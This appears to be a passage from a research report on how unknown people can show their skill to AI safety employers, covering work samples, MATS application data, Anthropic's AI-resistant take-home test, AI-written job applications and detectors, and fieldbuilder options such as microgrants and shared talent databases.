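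Whether better proof of skill would lead to more hiring depends on why a post is empty. If an organisation can supervise only one new researcher, a better portfolio changes who gets the place but not how many people are hired. But Kairos and Constellation describe non-research vacancies with many applicants and hardly any suitable ones. If some of those applicants are suitable but go unrecognised, a good case study could help fill a job that would otherwise stay open. The case for using work samples to expand the field is therefore strongest in operations and programme management, where newcomers get the least guidance on what to make.

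### Trying again

Many people who eventually get into AI safety programmes don't succeed the first time. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS applications, compares 567 people who had applied to an earlier cohort with 1,633 who hadn't. For summer 2026, research streams ranked 15.2 percent of the returning applicants and 6.2 percent of the first-timers.

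The analysis's own figures for the empirical track suggest that early screening does not account for most of this gap, although the analysis concludes that it does. About 49 percent of all returning applicants and 31 percent of all first-timers reached the streams in that track. The streams then ranked 25.9 percent of the returning applicants who reached them and 14.6 percent of the first-timers who did. The streams therefore favoured returning applicants at least as strongly as the earlier screening had, even though the two groups' average application scores were by then almost the same (2.51 and 2.44).

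Returning applicants may have improved, learned how to write the application, or got to know a mentor in the meantime. They may also have been better all along. Someone who narrowly missed a place has more reason to apply again than someone whom MATS rejected at once, and people whose circumstances haven't changed may not bother. We can't separate these explanations because the records don't include which cohort someone had applied to before or how far they got. Any one returning applicant's chances are still low, since the streams left about 85 percent of them unranked. They also face more rivals each time. According to *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, the seventh cohort had 878 applicants, well under half as many as in summer 2026.

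### What alumni credit

In a survey summarised in the same analysis, most of the 123 MATS alumni who replied worked at AI safety organisations. When they explained how MATS had helped them, they mentioned connections and a stronger CV most often, and skills less often. In an earlier survey, reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 8 percent of alumni thought MATS had made their publication "much higher" in quality.

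The recent alumni survey was voluntary, and those who had found jobs were probably more willing to answer. People are also poor judges of how they acquired a skill, and they more easily remember the person who made an introduction. Still, the answers fit the Polish results, in which contacts and visible work each helped people find jobs. A fellowship provides both, along with a well-known name, so its alumni's success doesn't show what a newcomer could achieve with a project alone.

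### How a project leads to a working relationship

For someone without contacts, a project is most useful when it gives a busy person a reason to start working with them. Suppose a hospital data analyst in Lima uses 60 questions to test whether chatbots give worse medical warnings in Quechua than in Spanish. She publishes the results and writes to the researcher whose scoring method she used. She includes one chart and asks whether an answer should count as a warning if it mentions the danger only in its last line. The researcher can reply in three minutes. He thinks it shouldn't, and adds that 60 questions are too few.

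Two weeks later she sends him a version with 240 questions and points out that the gap between the languages has halved. He has now seen her accept criticism and report a result that weakened her own claim, neither of which he could have seen in the original project. He mentions a fault in his team's scoring code, and she fixes it. When he next needs people for a part-time project, he invites her to join. After three months of weekly meetings, he can give another employer an accurate reference that includes her weaknesses. That employer offers her 20 hours of paid work, and later a contract.

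At each stage, somebody makes a slightly larger commitment based on what they have just seen, so nobody has to decide whether to hire a stranger. But the process can stop at any stage for reasons unrelated to the outsider's work. The researcher might not answer email, or might have no project for her to join.

Part-time remote programmes can provide the middle stages for people who can't arrange them privately. SPAR pairs participants with mentors for research projects lasting about three months. AI Safety Camp forms online teams around projects that the team leaders have proposed. Apart Research runs weekend research hackathons that people can join from home, and helps some teams develop their results afterwards.

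Employers can learn more about a participant from a long programme than from a short one. In a weekend, a participant can finish a project and get comments from judges, but that doesn't show whether they keep going when the work becomes tedious. A mentor who has watched them for three months can tell an employer something about that, though how much this helps depends on who knows the mentor. Before choosing a project, applicants can look up where the mentor's previous participants went and ask one of them how much contact they had with the mentor.

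### Two unfinished attempts

*Research Without Permission* was written by a woman who came to AI safety in her late thirties, after working on products at large technology companies and in relationship coaching and logistics. She applied for jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, and for two fellowships. She also offered to teach a short course at several engineering schools. None of them accepted her, and some never replied.

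She published the essays that came out of these applications in her own newsletter. Her regular readers were encouraging but rarely challenged anything, and she couldn't tell whether her ideas made sense. When she began posting in online AI communities, strangers gave her specific criticism that she found far more useful. That is the first stage of the sequence above, and she had not moved past it when she wrote. Her ideas about trust between people and AI systems were also hard for a stranger to check. She hoped to find a collaborator to build and test them with her, which might have given the next reader something more concrete to judge.

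The freelance web designer who worked unpaid for two AI safety groups got further. Career advisers and people at a London conference had confirmed that the field needed such skills, but after six months the designer still had no contract. An organisation can benefit from unpaid work and still lack the money to pay for more.

Things went better for the volunteer who became the main senior engineer on Inspect Evals and the applicant who entered MATS through OpenAI's stream. But both already had substantial experience, so neither case shows what would happen to someone with only a project.

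Readers also see a disproportionate share of successes, because people who give up rarely write about it. Suppose 200 people complete similar projects and ten find jobs. Six of those ten publish an account of their experience, as do four of the other 190. Someone who reads all ten accounts will see a success rate of 60 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent. They may also attribute the six people's success to a habit they shared, although most of the 190 may have had it too.

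### The cost of unpaid work

Someone who can spare eight hours a week needs about three months to finish a 100-hour project. At four hours a week, it takes nearly six months, and the job or fellowship that prompted it has probably closed by then. Someone living on savings can work full time, finish the project in two and a half weeks, and complete five like it in three months. An employer who sees five projects from this applicant and one from the applicant with eight hours a week may attribute the difference to talent or commitment.

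Even if projects work, they can take a lot of time in total. Suppose a 100-hour project raised someone's chance of getting a job by five percentage points, as the Johannesburg certificates did. On average, 20 people would have to complete one for each extra person hired. That is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time unpaid work, and the person hired might have displaced another applicant. The tests in Johannesburg took each person two days.

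Newcomers can reduce the risk by doing less before they ask for a response. In ten hours, the analyst in Lima could have tested 20 questions and sent the researcher a half-page note. If three people she respected had ignored it or thought the question unimportant, she would have saved 90 hours. Using work that someone already does for a living takes even less extra time. An accountant who has to write a procedure for her employer anyway can ask permission to publish a version without the confidential details. With paid trial tasks, the employer covers part of the cost.

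The web designer had heard rumours that organisations exploit people in this position. Newcomers who are worried about AI need unpaid work to get paid work, and many people expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. A short sample that the applicant chose and owns carries little risk of exploitation. A complete website carries more, because the organisation would otherwise have had to buy it. Before taking on a job that size, a volunteer can reasonably ask for a fixed end date, public credit and a reference, and ask whether there is budget to pay for the next job.

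## What is a work sample worth when AI could have made it?

Anthropic's own AI models have become too good for one of its best hiring tests. Tristan Hume, a lead on the company's performance optimisation team, described what happened in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026. Performance engineers make AI models run faster on specialised chips, and by late 2023 Anthropic had bought far more chips than its few performance engineers could handle. Hume asked on Twitter for people to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the team could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test.

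Candidates had four hours to speed up a slow program that ran on a simulated chip. They didn't need to know anything about deep learning. There was more to improve than anyone could finish, so a good score didn't depend on one lucky insight. Candidates could use AI tools, as they would on the job.

One person in the first batch scored far above the rest and, soon after being hired, found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. More than 1,000 people have now taken the test, and dozens of them work at Anthropic. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with little on their CVs to suggest how good they were. Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and Anthropic didn't hire the people who failed, so nobody knows how many good engineers the test missed. Still, this is a rare documented case of an AI company hiring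 people with little on their CVs because of a work sample.

### How Claude caught up

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate's four-hour score. Hume started a second version of the test from the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. He shortened it to two hours, mainly because candidates had trouble fitting four hours into a weekend.

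The second version worked for several months. Then Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and stopped, concluding, as most people do, that the chip's memory was too slow to allow further improvement. When Hume told it what score was possible, it found the trick to improving further, and by the end of two hours it had matched the best score a person had achieved in that time. That person had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

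Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and reasoned that if people still matter in a job done with AI, they should be able to distinguish themselves in a test that allows it. Others suggested passing only those who did much better than Claude alone. But people spend about half of the two-hour test understanding the problem, and Claude works so quickly that they would always be catching up, so their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

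Hume next tried a harder problem from real work at Anthropic, and Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because many engineers have written about similar ones. So the third version uses puzzles in a tiny, odd programming language that few people have written about. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume gave it. Candidates get no debugging tools and must decide whether building their own is worth the time.

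Early scores on the puzzles matched the quality of candidates' past work, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues outscored every candidate. These results are reassuring, but the original test was most valuable for candidates with little past work to compare their scores with. The puzzles also look much less like the job than the original test did, and Hume writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

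### The test and the team since January 2026

Anthropic published the original problem and invited people to send in their code and a CV if they could get the program below 1,487 clock cycles, Claude's best result when Opus 4.5 came out. A stranger could get the team's attention this way without a referral. The problem also became a public contest, with a leaderboard that Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes as a community project unconnected with Anthropic.

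A middling score on the published problem now means very little. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, dmytro reports reaching 2,160 cycles with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in about half an hour for $3. Two more hours of computing barely improved the result, so a score well below 1,487 cycles was still impressive at the time. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so Opus 4.5's difficulty with the puzzles is weak evidence that a current model would struggle with them.

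*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge and implementation. 华尔街见闻's Chinese news article on the study, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, reports that AI affected performance engineering especially strongly, and that one interviewee said it had changed what the team looked for almost overnight.

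Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's finding that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent since early 2025. The company tripled in size in a year and hires more technical staff than before, so the number of junior hires may have fallen less sharply than their share. But new graduates, whom the original test was so good at finding, now make up a much smaller part of its technical hires.

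### Letters that anyone can write

The best evidence on what AI does to job applications comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application had a price and a short letter. An AI model graded about 1.6 million of the letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the task. Questions about tailoring the letter to the job counted double, and copied letters got no points for tailoring.

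Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, writing an application letter one standard deviation better than another raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to care about the letters, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored ones and were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. The effort took only about a minute and a half on average, but many applicants skipped it.

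In April 2023, the website added a button that wrote the letter automatically. By spring 2024, a better letter was worth only about $15 to employers, and letter quality no longer predicted whether the person hired would do the job successfully. Among letters written with the button, those that took the least time scored highest.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In this extreme case, which nobody has observed, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found no clear change in the number of workers hired or jobs completed in the five months after the button appeared. The damage may be smaller than the simulation suggests, or may take longer to appear.

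Cui and colleagues compared workers whose membership included the AI letter-writing button with workers whose membership didn't. People who had previously written generic letters improved most, so letters became more alike. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the button, because employers couldn't tell which letters were which. Careful writers therefore benefited less from their work because other people used AI.

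A 60-hour evaluation of an AI model has data, code and a result that a reader can check, while a 90-second letter contains little to check. The Freelancer.com studies are therefore most relevant to the parts of an AI safety application that resemble letters, such as statements of motivation and short essays.

### Who gets flagged

Many applicants to MATS seem to have used AI for those parts. For summer 2026, MATS ran applicants' writing through Pangram, which estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a passage. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS applications, reports that 772 of the 2,104 applicants whose writing Pangram analysed (37 percent) had at least one answer that scored 0.9 or more out of 1.

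Pangram flagged about half of the answers for technical governance, just over 40 percent of those for policy and strategy, and about a third of those for empirical research. It flagged only 7 to 12 percent of separate writing samples, which applicants may have written earlier or more carefully.

Streams ranked 5.1 percent of the applicants whom Pangram flagged on the most widely analysed answer, and 9.7 percent of those with a score of zero. But AI scores were a poor predictor of who would be ranked. In a randomly chosen pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one would have the lower score about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The analysis doesn't show whether reviewers penalised writing that looked AI-generated or whether the answers were worse.

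A flag can also be wrong. Cui and colleagues describe current detectors as error-prone and unreliable, and small errors add up when a detector checks several answers from each person. Suppose, with invented rates, that a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of answers by native English speakers and 8 percent of answers by people who write in a second language and correct their grammar with software. If each person submits three answers and the errors are independent, the share of honest applicants with at least one flag is

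1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent, for the native speakers, and 1 − 0.92³, or about 22 percent, for the others.

According to the analysis itself, false positives are a particular risk for second-language writers who use ChatGPT or Grammarly for editing. Some of them will be following instructions, since Anthropic asks job applicants to write a first draft themselves and then refine it with Claude. An applicant in Jakarta who does this, and sends a similar answer to a fellowship that uses a detector, may appear to have written none of it. But if the applicant skips the editing, readers may mistake unpolished writing for poor reasoning.

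A selector can respond to a flag by asking the applicant a question, such as why they preferred one research agenda to another. Applicants can protect themselves by keeping their first drafts, in whatever language they wrote them.

### The same artifact from many more people

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 60 percent of suitable people and 6 percent of unsuitable ones could produce a strong artifact, which gave its maker a 34 percent chance of being suitable. If AI raises the 6 percent to 30, the chance becomes

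0.05 × 0.60 ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.030 ÷ 0.315, or about 9.5 percent.

The employer now receives 315 strong artifacts instead of 87, but there are still only 30 suitable people among those who submitted them. Reading each one for half an hour would take about 158 hours, up from 44.

AI would presumably help the suitable applicants too. If 90 percent of them could produce the artifact, the chance that someone with it is suitable would recover only to about 14 percent. Having no artifact would look worse than before, because only five of the 670 people without one would be suitable, or fewer than one in 100, compared with one in 50 originally. The artifact would become like an introductory certificate that nearly every applicant has.

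These numbers are invented, and the real ones surely differ between kinds of work. With AI, it takes almost no effort to produce a neat summary of other people's papers. AI is less help with interviewing 12 nurses in Nairobi about the medical advice they get from chatbots, because their answers aren't on the internet. A dishonest applicant could invent the interviews, but an employer could ask to speak to one of the nurses.

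### Six ways to respond

Employers can respond by changing the rules, the task or what they look at.

| Response | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI | Skill without help | Honest applicants lose to people who break the rule |
| Allow AI and judge the result | How good the person's work would be in the job | A good result may have needed little from the applicant |
| Ask the applicant to defend the work live | Understanding | Takes staff time, and favours confident speakers |
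| Inspect the working history | Decisions, mistakes and corrections | Slow to read, and AI can invent one |
| Set an unfamiliar problem | Reasoning where the model has few examples to draw on | Costly to design, and stronger models may soon solve it |
| Hold a longer trial | Judgement and reliability with AI at hand | Only a few people can have one |

Anthropic's general rules come closest to a ban. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025, last updated in July) encourages candidates to use AI to prepare for interviews and polish their own drafts. It forbids AI in take-home tests and live interviews unless the company says otherwise, because Anthropic wants to assess candidates' own skills and see how they think. Hume's test is one of the exceptions.

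Neel Nanda's MATS stream takes the opposite approach and encourages applicants to use AI on its research task. The two policies test different abilities. A candidate who can't find a bug unaided may still do excellent research with Claude, and Nanda wants to find that person. An employer who worries that staff will approve faulty AI code without understanding it has a reason to test how candidates work without AI.

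A ban on AI is useful only to the extent that the employer can enforce it. Suppose 100 people take an unsupervised test that AI can pass. Thirty ignore the ban and pass, and ten of the other 70 pass on their own. Three-quarters of those who advance have cheated, and the employer has rejected 60 people who followed the rules. Allowing AI is usually fairer for an unsupervised task. A ban is more likely to work when someone supervises the candidate in person or watches their shared screen.

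When an employer allows AI, it helps to know what the model produces alone. An applicant can give the model the whole task once, with a simple request, publish the result as a baseline, and explain what they changed. Hume objected to comparing people with Claude because the people had only two hours. Someone working on a portfolio has weeks to find what the model missed.

### Asking the maker

A short conversation can recover much of the information that AI has removed from an artifact. In the example with 315 strong artifacts, suppose 24 of the 30 suitable makers can explain their choices well in a 15-minute call, but only about a tenth of the 285 others can. About 46 percent of the people who pass the call could then do the job, a higher share than among people who made strong artifacts before AI.

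The questions have to go beyond what the write-up already explains. For example, an interviewer could ask the hospital analyst in Lima, who tested whether chatbots give worse medical warnings in Quechua than in Spanish, to leave out every question about pregnancy. Before rerunning the test, she would predict whether the gap between the languages will grow. She can use an AI tool to make the change. If she knows her data, she might say that the gap will shrink because the pregnancy questions contained the hardest medical terms. Someone who had delegated the project could rerun the test just as fast, but would struggle to explain the prediction.

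Some people will learn an AI-made project thoroughly before the call. They may not have been able to do the work themselves, but they understand it, and for some jobs that is most of what the employer needs. Hidden AI help during the call is harder to deal with, and so is the disadvantage for people who are nervous or speak English slowly. Interviewers can reduce that disadvantage by letting candidates take their time and answer by pointing at the data. Asking everyone the same few questions, such as which result would have changed their mind, makes the call more like a structured interview.

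An employer can draw these questions from the working history. Rather than read hundreds of messages between the analyst and her AI tool, the employer could ask for two extracts, one where she rejected the tool's output and one where its output led her to correct a mistake. In the first, she might reject a translation because it used a word from another region's Quechua. A dishonest applicant could use AI to write both extracts, so the interviewer should pick another moment from the project's record and ask what was happening then.

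Novel problems are less practical for small organisations. Hume had a simulated chip, early access to new Claude models and an expert's time, and still had to replace the test twice in about two years. A nonprofit with five staff can more easily ask candidates to comment on an unpublished result from its own work. AI tools can still help with that task, but they can't draw on a published discussion of the answer.

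### Does judgement show more clearly now?

In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) is optimistic about newcomers. He is a hiring manager at Anthropic, and in October 2026 he stopped giving coding interviews to candidates for his own team. He had found the interviews a weak but useful predictor of success. Now Claude is better at the exercises than the candidates are, and his most effective colleagues succeed regardless of how well they do on such exercises. He has seen relatively new engineers overtake people who are probably better programmers.

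He advises engineers without status to find out what an organisation is trying to achieve, choose one ambitious idea that would help, and build a working prototype over a weekend. When building was expensive, a junior engineer had to win support before anyone would try their idea, but now they can build it first and show people the result. He warns against putting too many ideas into one prototype, because three excellent ones can get lost among 20 bad ones. A well-chosen idea makes it obvious why the project matters and who should run it.

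Most of this advice is for people who already have a job and can find out what their manager's manager wants, while an outsider has to guess. The junior share of hires at Rieseberg's own company also fell by two-thirds while these opportunities were opening up, so any advantage newcomers had did not protect their share of the jobs.

Other evidence also suggests that human judgement still adds something. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that most people sent AI-written letters with little or no editing, but workers were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer than they usually did revising the AI's draft. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for such letters. Workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, which would explain some of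 this rise.

Checking AI's work has also become a larger part of the job. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their AI agents produce. Hume says performance engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. A work sample in which someone catches a serious error in an AI's output therefore shows them doing part of the actual job.

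However, the applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI on its research-taste test scored about as well as the top group. If the flags were right, AI can write answers that look like excellent judgement to a grader. Hume's results were more mixed. In Anthropic's own testing system, Opus 4.5 beat the best two-hour human score and kept improving with more time, but the best human solution with no time limit was still much better.

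Polish, length and working code once showed a newcomer's effort, but now they show very little. A careful expert can still see good decisions in a project, particularly if they can talk to its maker. But relying on that judgment makes experts' time more important than before, and AI safety employers were already short of it.

### Back to people with a record

On Freelancer.com, employers turned to workers' records when cover letters became less informative. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation on the site and getting a reply from an employer rose by 22 percent after the AI button appeared. Galdin and Silbert estimate a similar change among the applications that employers probably looked at.

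| One standard deviation more of | Worth to employers before ChatGPT | Worth in spring and summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter quality | $26 | $15 |
| Reputation on the website | $28 | $46 |

Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. It may also be a poor substitute, because in Galdin and Silbert's model, workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that their letters had revealed.

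Unlike a referral, a reputation score is open to anyone who completes a job on the website, and a stranger can read it. AI safety has no such score, so an employer who stops trusting written work has to rely on previous jobs, well-known fellowships and the opinions of people they know. Nobody has measured whether AI safety employers use referrals more than they did before AI could write applications and code. They have a clear reason to, however, because a former supervisor watched the candidate work and can say which parts the candidate did themselves.

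A live defence gives a stranger part of the same information, but someone has to make time for each conversation. At 15 minutes each, talking to all 315 people with strong artifacts would take about 79 hours. An employer with ten hours can talk to 40 of them, and will probably start with those a colleague has heard of.

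## What could fieldbuilders do to help unknown people prove themselves?

Most of the current ideas come from two sources. The Russian-language editor who described the barriers to entering AI safety asked fieldbuilders for paid part-time ways into the field, remote networks, recognition of demonstrated skill over local credentials, a clear order of steps, and an end to rewarding only people who can go months without an income. MATS Research collected six recommendations from employers: longer observation of candidates, four-week work trials, standard written evaluations from mentors, practice on production code, placements inside policy institutions, and broader teaching about AI strategy.

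The editor worries mainly about what applicants have to pay, and employers worry about hiring the wrong person, so some of their ideas conflict. Employers think a placement in a congressional office or government agency is far more valuable than a solo policy project, because fellows learn how government works and meet people there. But a policy analyst in Nairobi can't do a placement like that from home and may not have the right citizenship. Practice on production code would be easier to offer remotely, since fellows could send changes to a shared codebase.

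No fieldbuilder has published a test of any of these measures on AI safety applicants. The case for them depends on a few working examples and on evidence from other fields.

### Showing people what good work looks like

Instead of the usual advice to write publicly, the editor would tell newcomers to make one visible piece of work that shows the kind of contribution they want to make. Newcomers can follow this advice only if they know what counts in each track. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* draws on interviews with dozens of people at organisations such as Coefficient Giving, and lists projects that professionals thought worthwhile but had no time for. BlueDot has also published *AI safety strategist work test*, a background document for one of its hiring tests.

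Fieldbuilders could also publish, with permission, a weak, an adequate and a strong answer to an old work test and explain the marks, because a list of tasks doesn't show people what standard to reach. This might take an expert two or three days for each track. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* had seen a quicker version work in large hiring rounds, where employers told everyone what strong candidates had done and what weaker ones had missed.

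The post compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all encouraged people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating for someone who has already finished its courses. Some letters were more useful. Constellation explained what had made past applicants stand out, and ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant. MATS sent one third-stage applicant long comments, many written by AI, on their work test.

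Written criteria also help assessors. An industry hiring manager described a recruitment round that failed because the panel members had different ideas of a strong candidate, and the disagreement didn't show in their final scores. Before the next round, they wrote down their criteria and agreed how much each one mattered. They found that discussion more useful than the scores.

The main objection to publishing the criteria is that applicants will write to them, or have AI do it. That is a good reason to keep the live task secret and to question applicants about their answers, but a weaker reason to keep the criteria secret, because applicants with friends in the field already know them.

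### Paying for small pieces of work

An organisation can pay an unknown person a fixed fee for a task it needs done, such as checking 50 items in an evaluation or summarising the responses to a consultation. This lets people who can't afford to work for free compete with people who can. The editor argues that a small task with a definite product limits the risk for funders, who may object to spending scarce money on unproven people. The funder gets a piece of work and learns something about the person who did it.

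Microgrants are the closest existing scheme of any size. As of late November 2026, BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* lets people ask for up to $20,000 for their time, computing, travel or events. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days. By then, BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200. The scheme used to be much smaller. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 early grants that averaged about $650, most of them for computing.

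Some of the people who would gain most can't use the scheme. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries, including India, China and Russia. It is also more likely to fund people who have taken or taught its courses or are already active in the field. Its *Career Transition Grants* support people who commit to AI safety full time, which excludes anyone who has to keep another job.

A microgrant also ends differently from a paid task. The recipient sends BlueDot a short report within 60 days of finishing, and BlueDot offers introductions and invitations to events. BlueDot doesn't promise in its terms that an expert will assess the work, so the recipient may still have to find someone to read it.

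### Reviewers may run out before money does

If a fieldbuilder paid 100 people $300 each for a task, and an expert spent 90 minutes reading each result and writing an assessment, the payments would total $30,000 and the reviews would take 150 hours. A funder could double the money with one decision. But five experts who can each spare two hours a week would need 15 weeks to finish the reviews, and employers already want those experts to supervise new staff.

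Funders have the same problem. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. The post advertises grantmaking jobs at Coefficient Giving, which creates an incentive to emphasise the shortage. GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, another job advertisement, describes the problem of finding the best 30 people among 15,000 applications. Reading alone would take 1,250 hours at five minutes per application.

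A fieldbuilder could divide up the reading in several ways.

| Arrangement for 100 tasks | Expert time |
|---|---|
| One expert reads each result for 90 minutes | 150 hours |
| Two experts each read it for 90 minutes, then discuss it for 20 | 367 hours |
| One expert skims each result for ten minutes, then spends 90 minutes on each of the best 30 | 62 hours |

Skimming saves the most time but favours work that makes a good first impression. Fieldbuilders could also find more reviewers. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for giving part-time grantmakers their own budgets, because any one grantmaker's network, location and expertise limit what they notice. A part-time grantmaker in Lagos might spot people that a foundation in San Francisco would miss, although applicants would then need to be known in Lagos.

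### Could AI do the reading?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI models can judge ideas for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher had confidently scored one proposal at least two points above the other after the discussion. Scores from researchers outside that discussion were higher for the same proposal about 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60 percent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

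Fable 5's score is based on only 92 pairs, so its margin of error is at least ten points either way. According to *TASTE*, the researchers' online summary, it scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. On those pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to concentrate on this. A marker with the same habit would underrate an applicant who noticed that a different question mattered more.

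Readers of the summary objected that the researchers had discussed their scores and the models had not. One of the researchers behind the study agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of people after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted this was enough to form a considered opinion. Stronger models have come out since August, but nobody has published their scores.

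The results for people matter at least as much to fieldbuilders. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance, even though they all had the same marking guide. Agreement rose to 68 percent for confident judgements made after a discussion. Baig and colleagues traced 17 percent of the disagreements to someone misreading the proposal, 23 percent to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21 percent to differences in how much researchers valued importance, novelty and ease.

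The proposals all came from one AI system that had already discarded its weaker ideas, so they were probably more alike than 100 newcomers' projects would be. Even so, one expert's opinion of a research plan looks like a poor basis for rejecting someone. A fieldbuilder may need the 367-hour arrangement to judge research taste fairly. Tasks with checkable answers, such as finding errors in a data set, take much less time.

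AI can help most with the parts of a review that have a right answer, such as rerunning code, recalculating a margin of error and comparing a chart with the data behind it. If that cut the expert's reading from 90 minutes to 60, the 100 tasks would take 100 hours. Kairos reports that a surge in applications has forced it to get better at automating its screening. Programmes that automate screening could have an expert read a random sample of rejected applications to find out which good people the software misses.

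### Hiding names and sharing results

Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) describes blind marking in practice. After reading the applications, staff usually give candidates a paid work test before any interview, and mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Hiding the names is easy, but a candidate may spend five hours on a test, and marking a full round may take a week.

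Coefficient Giving hasn't published a comparison of blind and named marking. The best evidence that hiding names matters comes from peer review, where reviewers were kinder to papers by famous authors. Blind marking doesn't help people who are rejected on their CVs before the test. Programmes could set a short task before reading CVs, but they would have many more answers to mark. Markers who can't see names may still penalise awkward English, so they should score reasoning and prose separately.

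An applicant who does well in one organisation's test usually has to start again at the next. The review of rejection letters suggests that programmes should refer their "near misses", people they would have accepted with more places, to other organisations. Employers could also recruit together for similar jobs and keep a shared list of people who have qualified, which one commenter says is common in some industries.

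Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons for this purpose. Organisations contribute information about applicants and participants who have consented, and other organisations can search it when they recruit. Candidates can view their profiles, add to them or withdraw. The pilot includes MATS and Constellation. Nobody has reported yet whether the database gets people hired.

The review's author doubts that organisations would trust each other's judgement, and is unsure whether sharing the data would comply with privacy law. Sharing results can also let one test's mistake affect several employers' decisions. Suppose a capable applicant has a 50 percent chance of passing any one employer's test. With five independent tests, they have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of passing at least one. If all five employers rely on the same result, the chance is only 50 percent. Sharing only good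 results and letting people retake the test after a few months would reduce this harm, although employers might still hold a missing result against someone.

### Longer observation or shorter trials

Employers want mentors to provide a standard evaluation of their fellows, which would cover research taste, speed, communication and independence. A mentor could write one in perhaps an hour, and the fellow could show it to employers who have never met either of them.

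A form alone may not separate these qualities, since people who scored high on one in MATS's internal ratings tended to score high on the others. Mentors also have a reason to inflate their ratings if they know employers will read them. Exaggerating would be harder if the form asked for an example of each quality and where the fellow ranked among the last ten people the mentor had supervised.

Employers disagreed about how long they needed to watch a candidate. Some found three-month projects too short. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which they expected to screen four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. Only three such trials fit into 12 weeks, so to screen that many, supervisors would probably also have to take more people at a time and would see less of each.

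Four weeks may be enough to show whether someone works well with a particular team. They are less likely to show whether that person can choose a research direction, since a bad choice may take months to become obvious. MATS's *How it works* describes a Residency that allows longer observation and regularly assesses each project. But the Residency takes at most 30 people a year and selects them on their previous work, references and a short plan, so unknown people would already need to have proved themselves.

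A four-week trial is also difficult for anyone who has a job or needs a visa. The same 160 hours spread over 16 weeks would fit around many jobs and let the employer see how the person works over a longer period, but the employer would have to wait almost three months longer to decide.

### Remote cohorts and the Generator Residency

The editor wants fieldbuilders to help outsiders build a network by offering remote reading groups, office hours, project matching, and cohorts for particular regions or languages. Many people want something like this. SPAR, the part-time remote research programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept more than 500 people, or about one in 12.

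However, Kairos considers short in-person workshops the best way to get people who already know about AI safety to move into it full time. This is Kairos's impression of its own events, but it fits the editor's complaint that remote tickets give people the talks but no introductions. Regional cohorts are a possible compromise. For example, ten people in Nairobi could meet weekly and share a remote mentor whom employers in San Francisco know.

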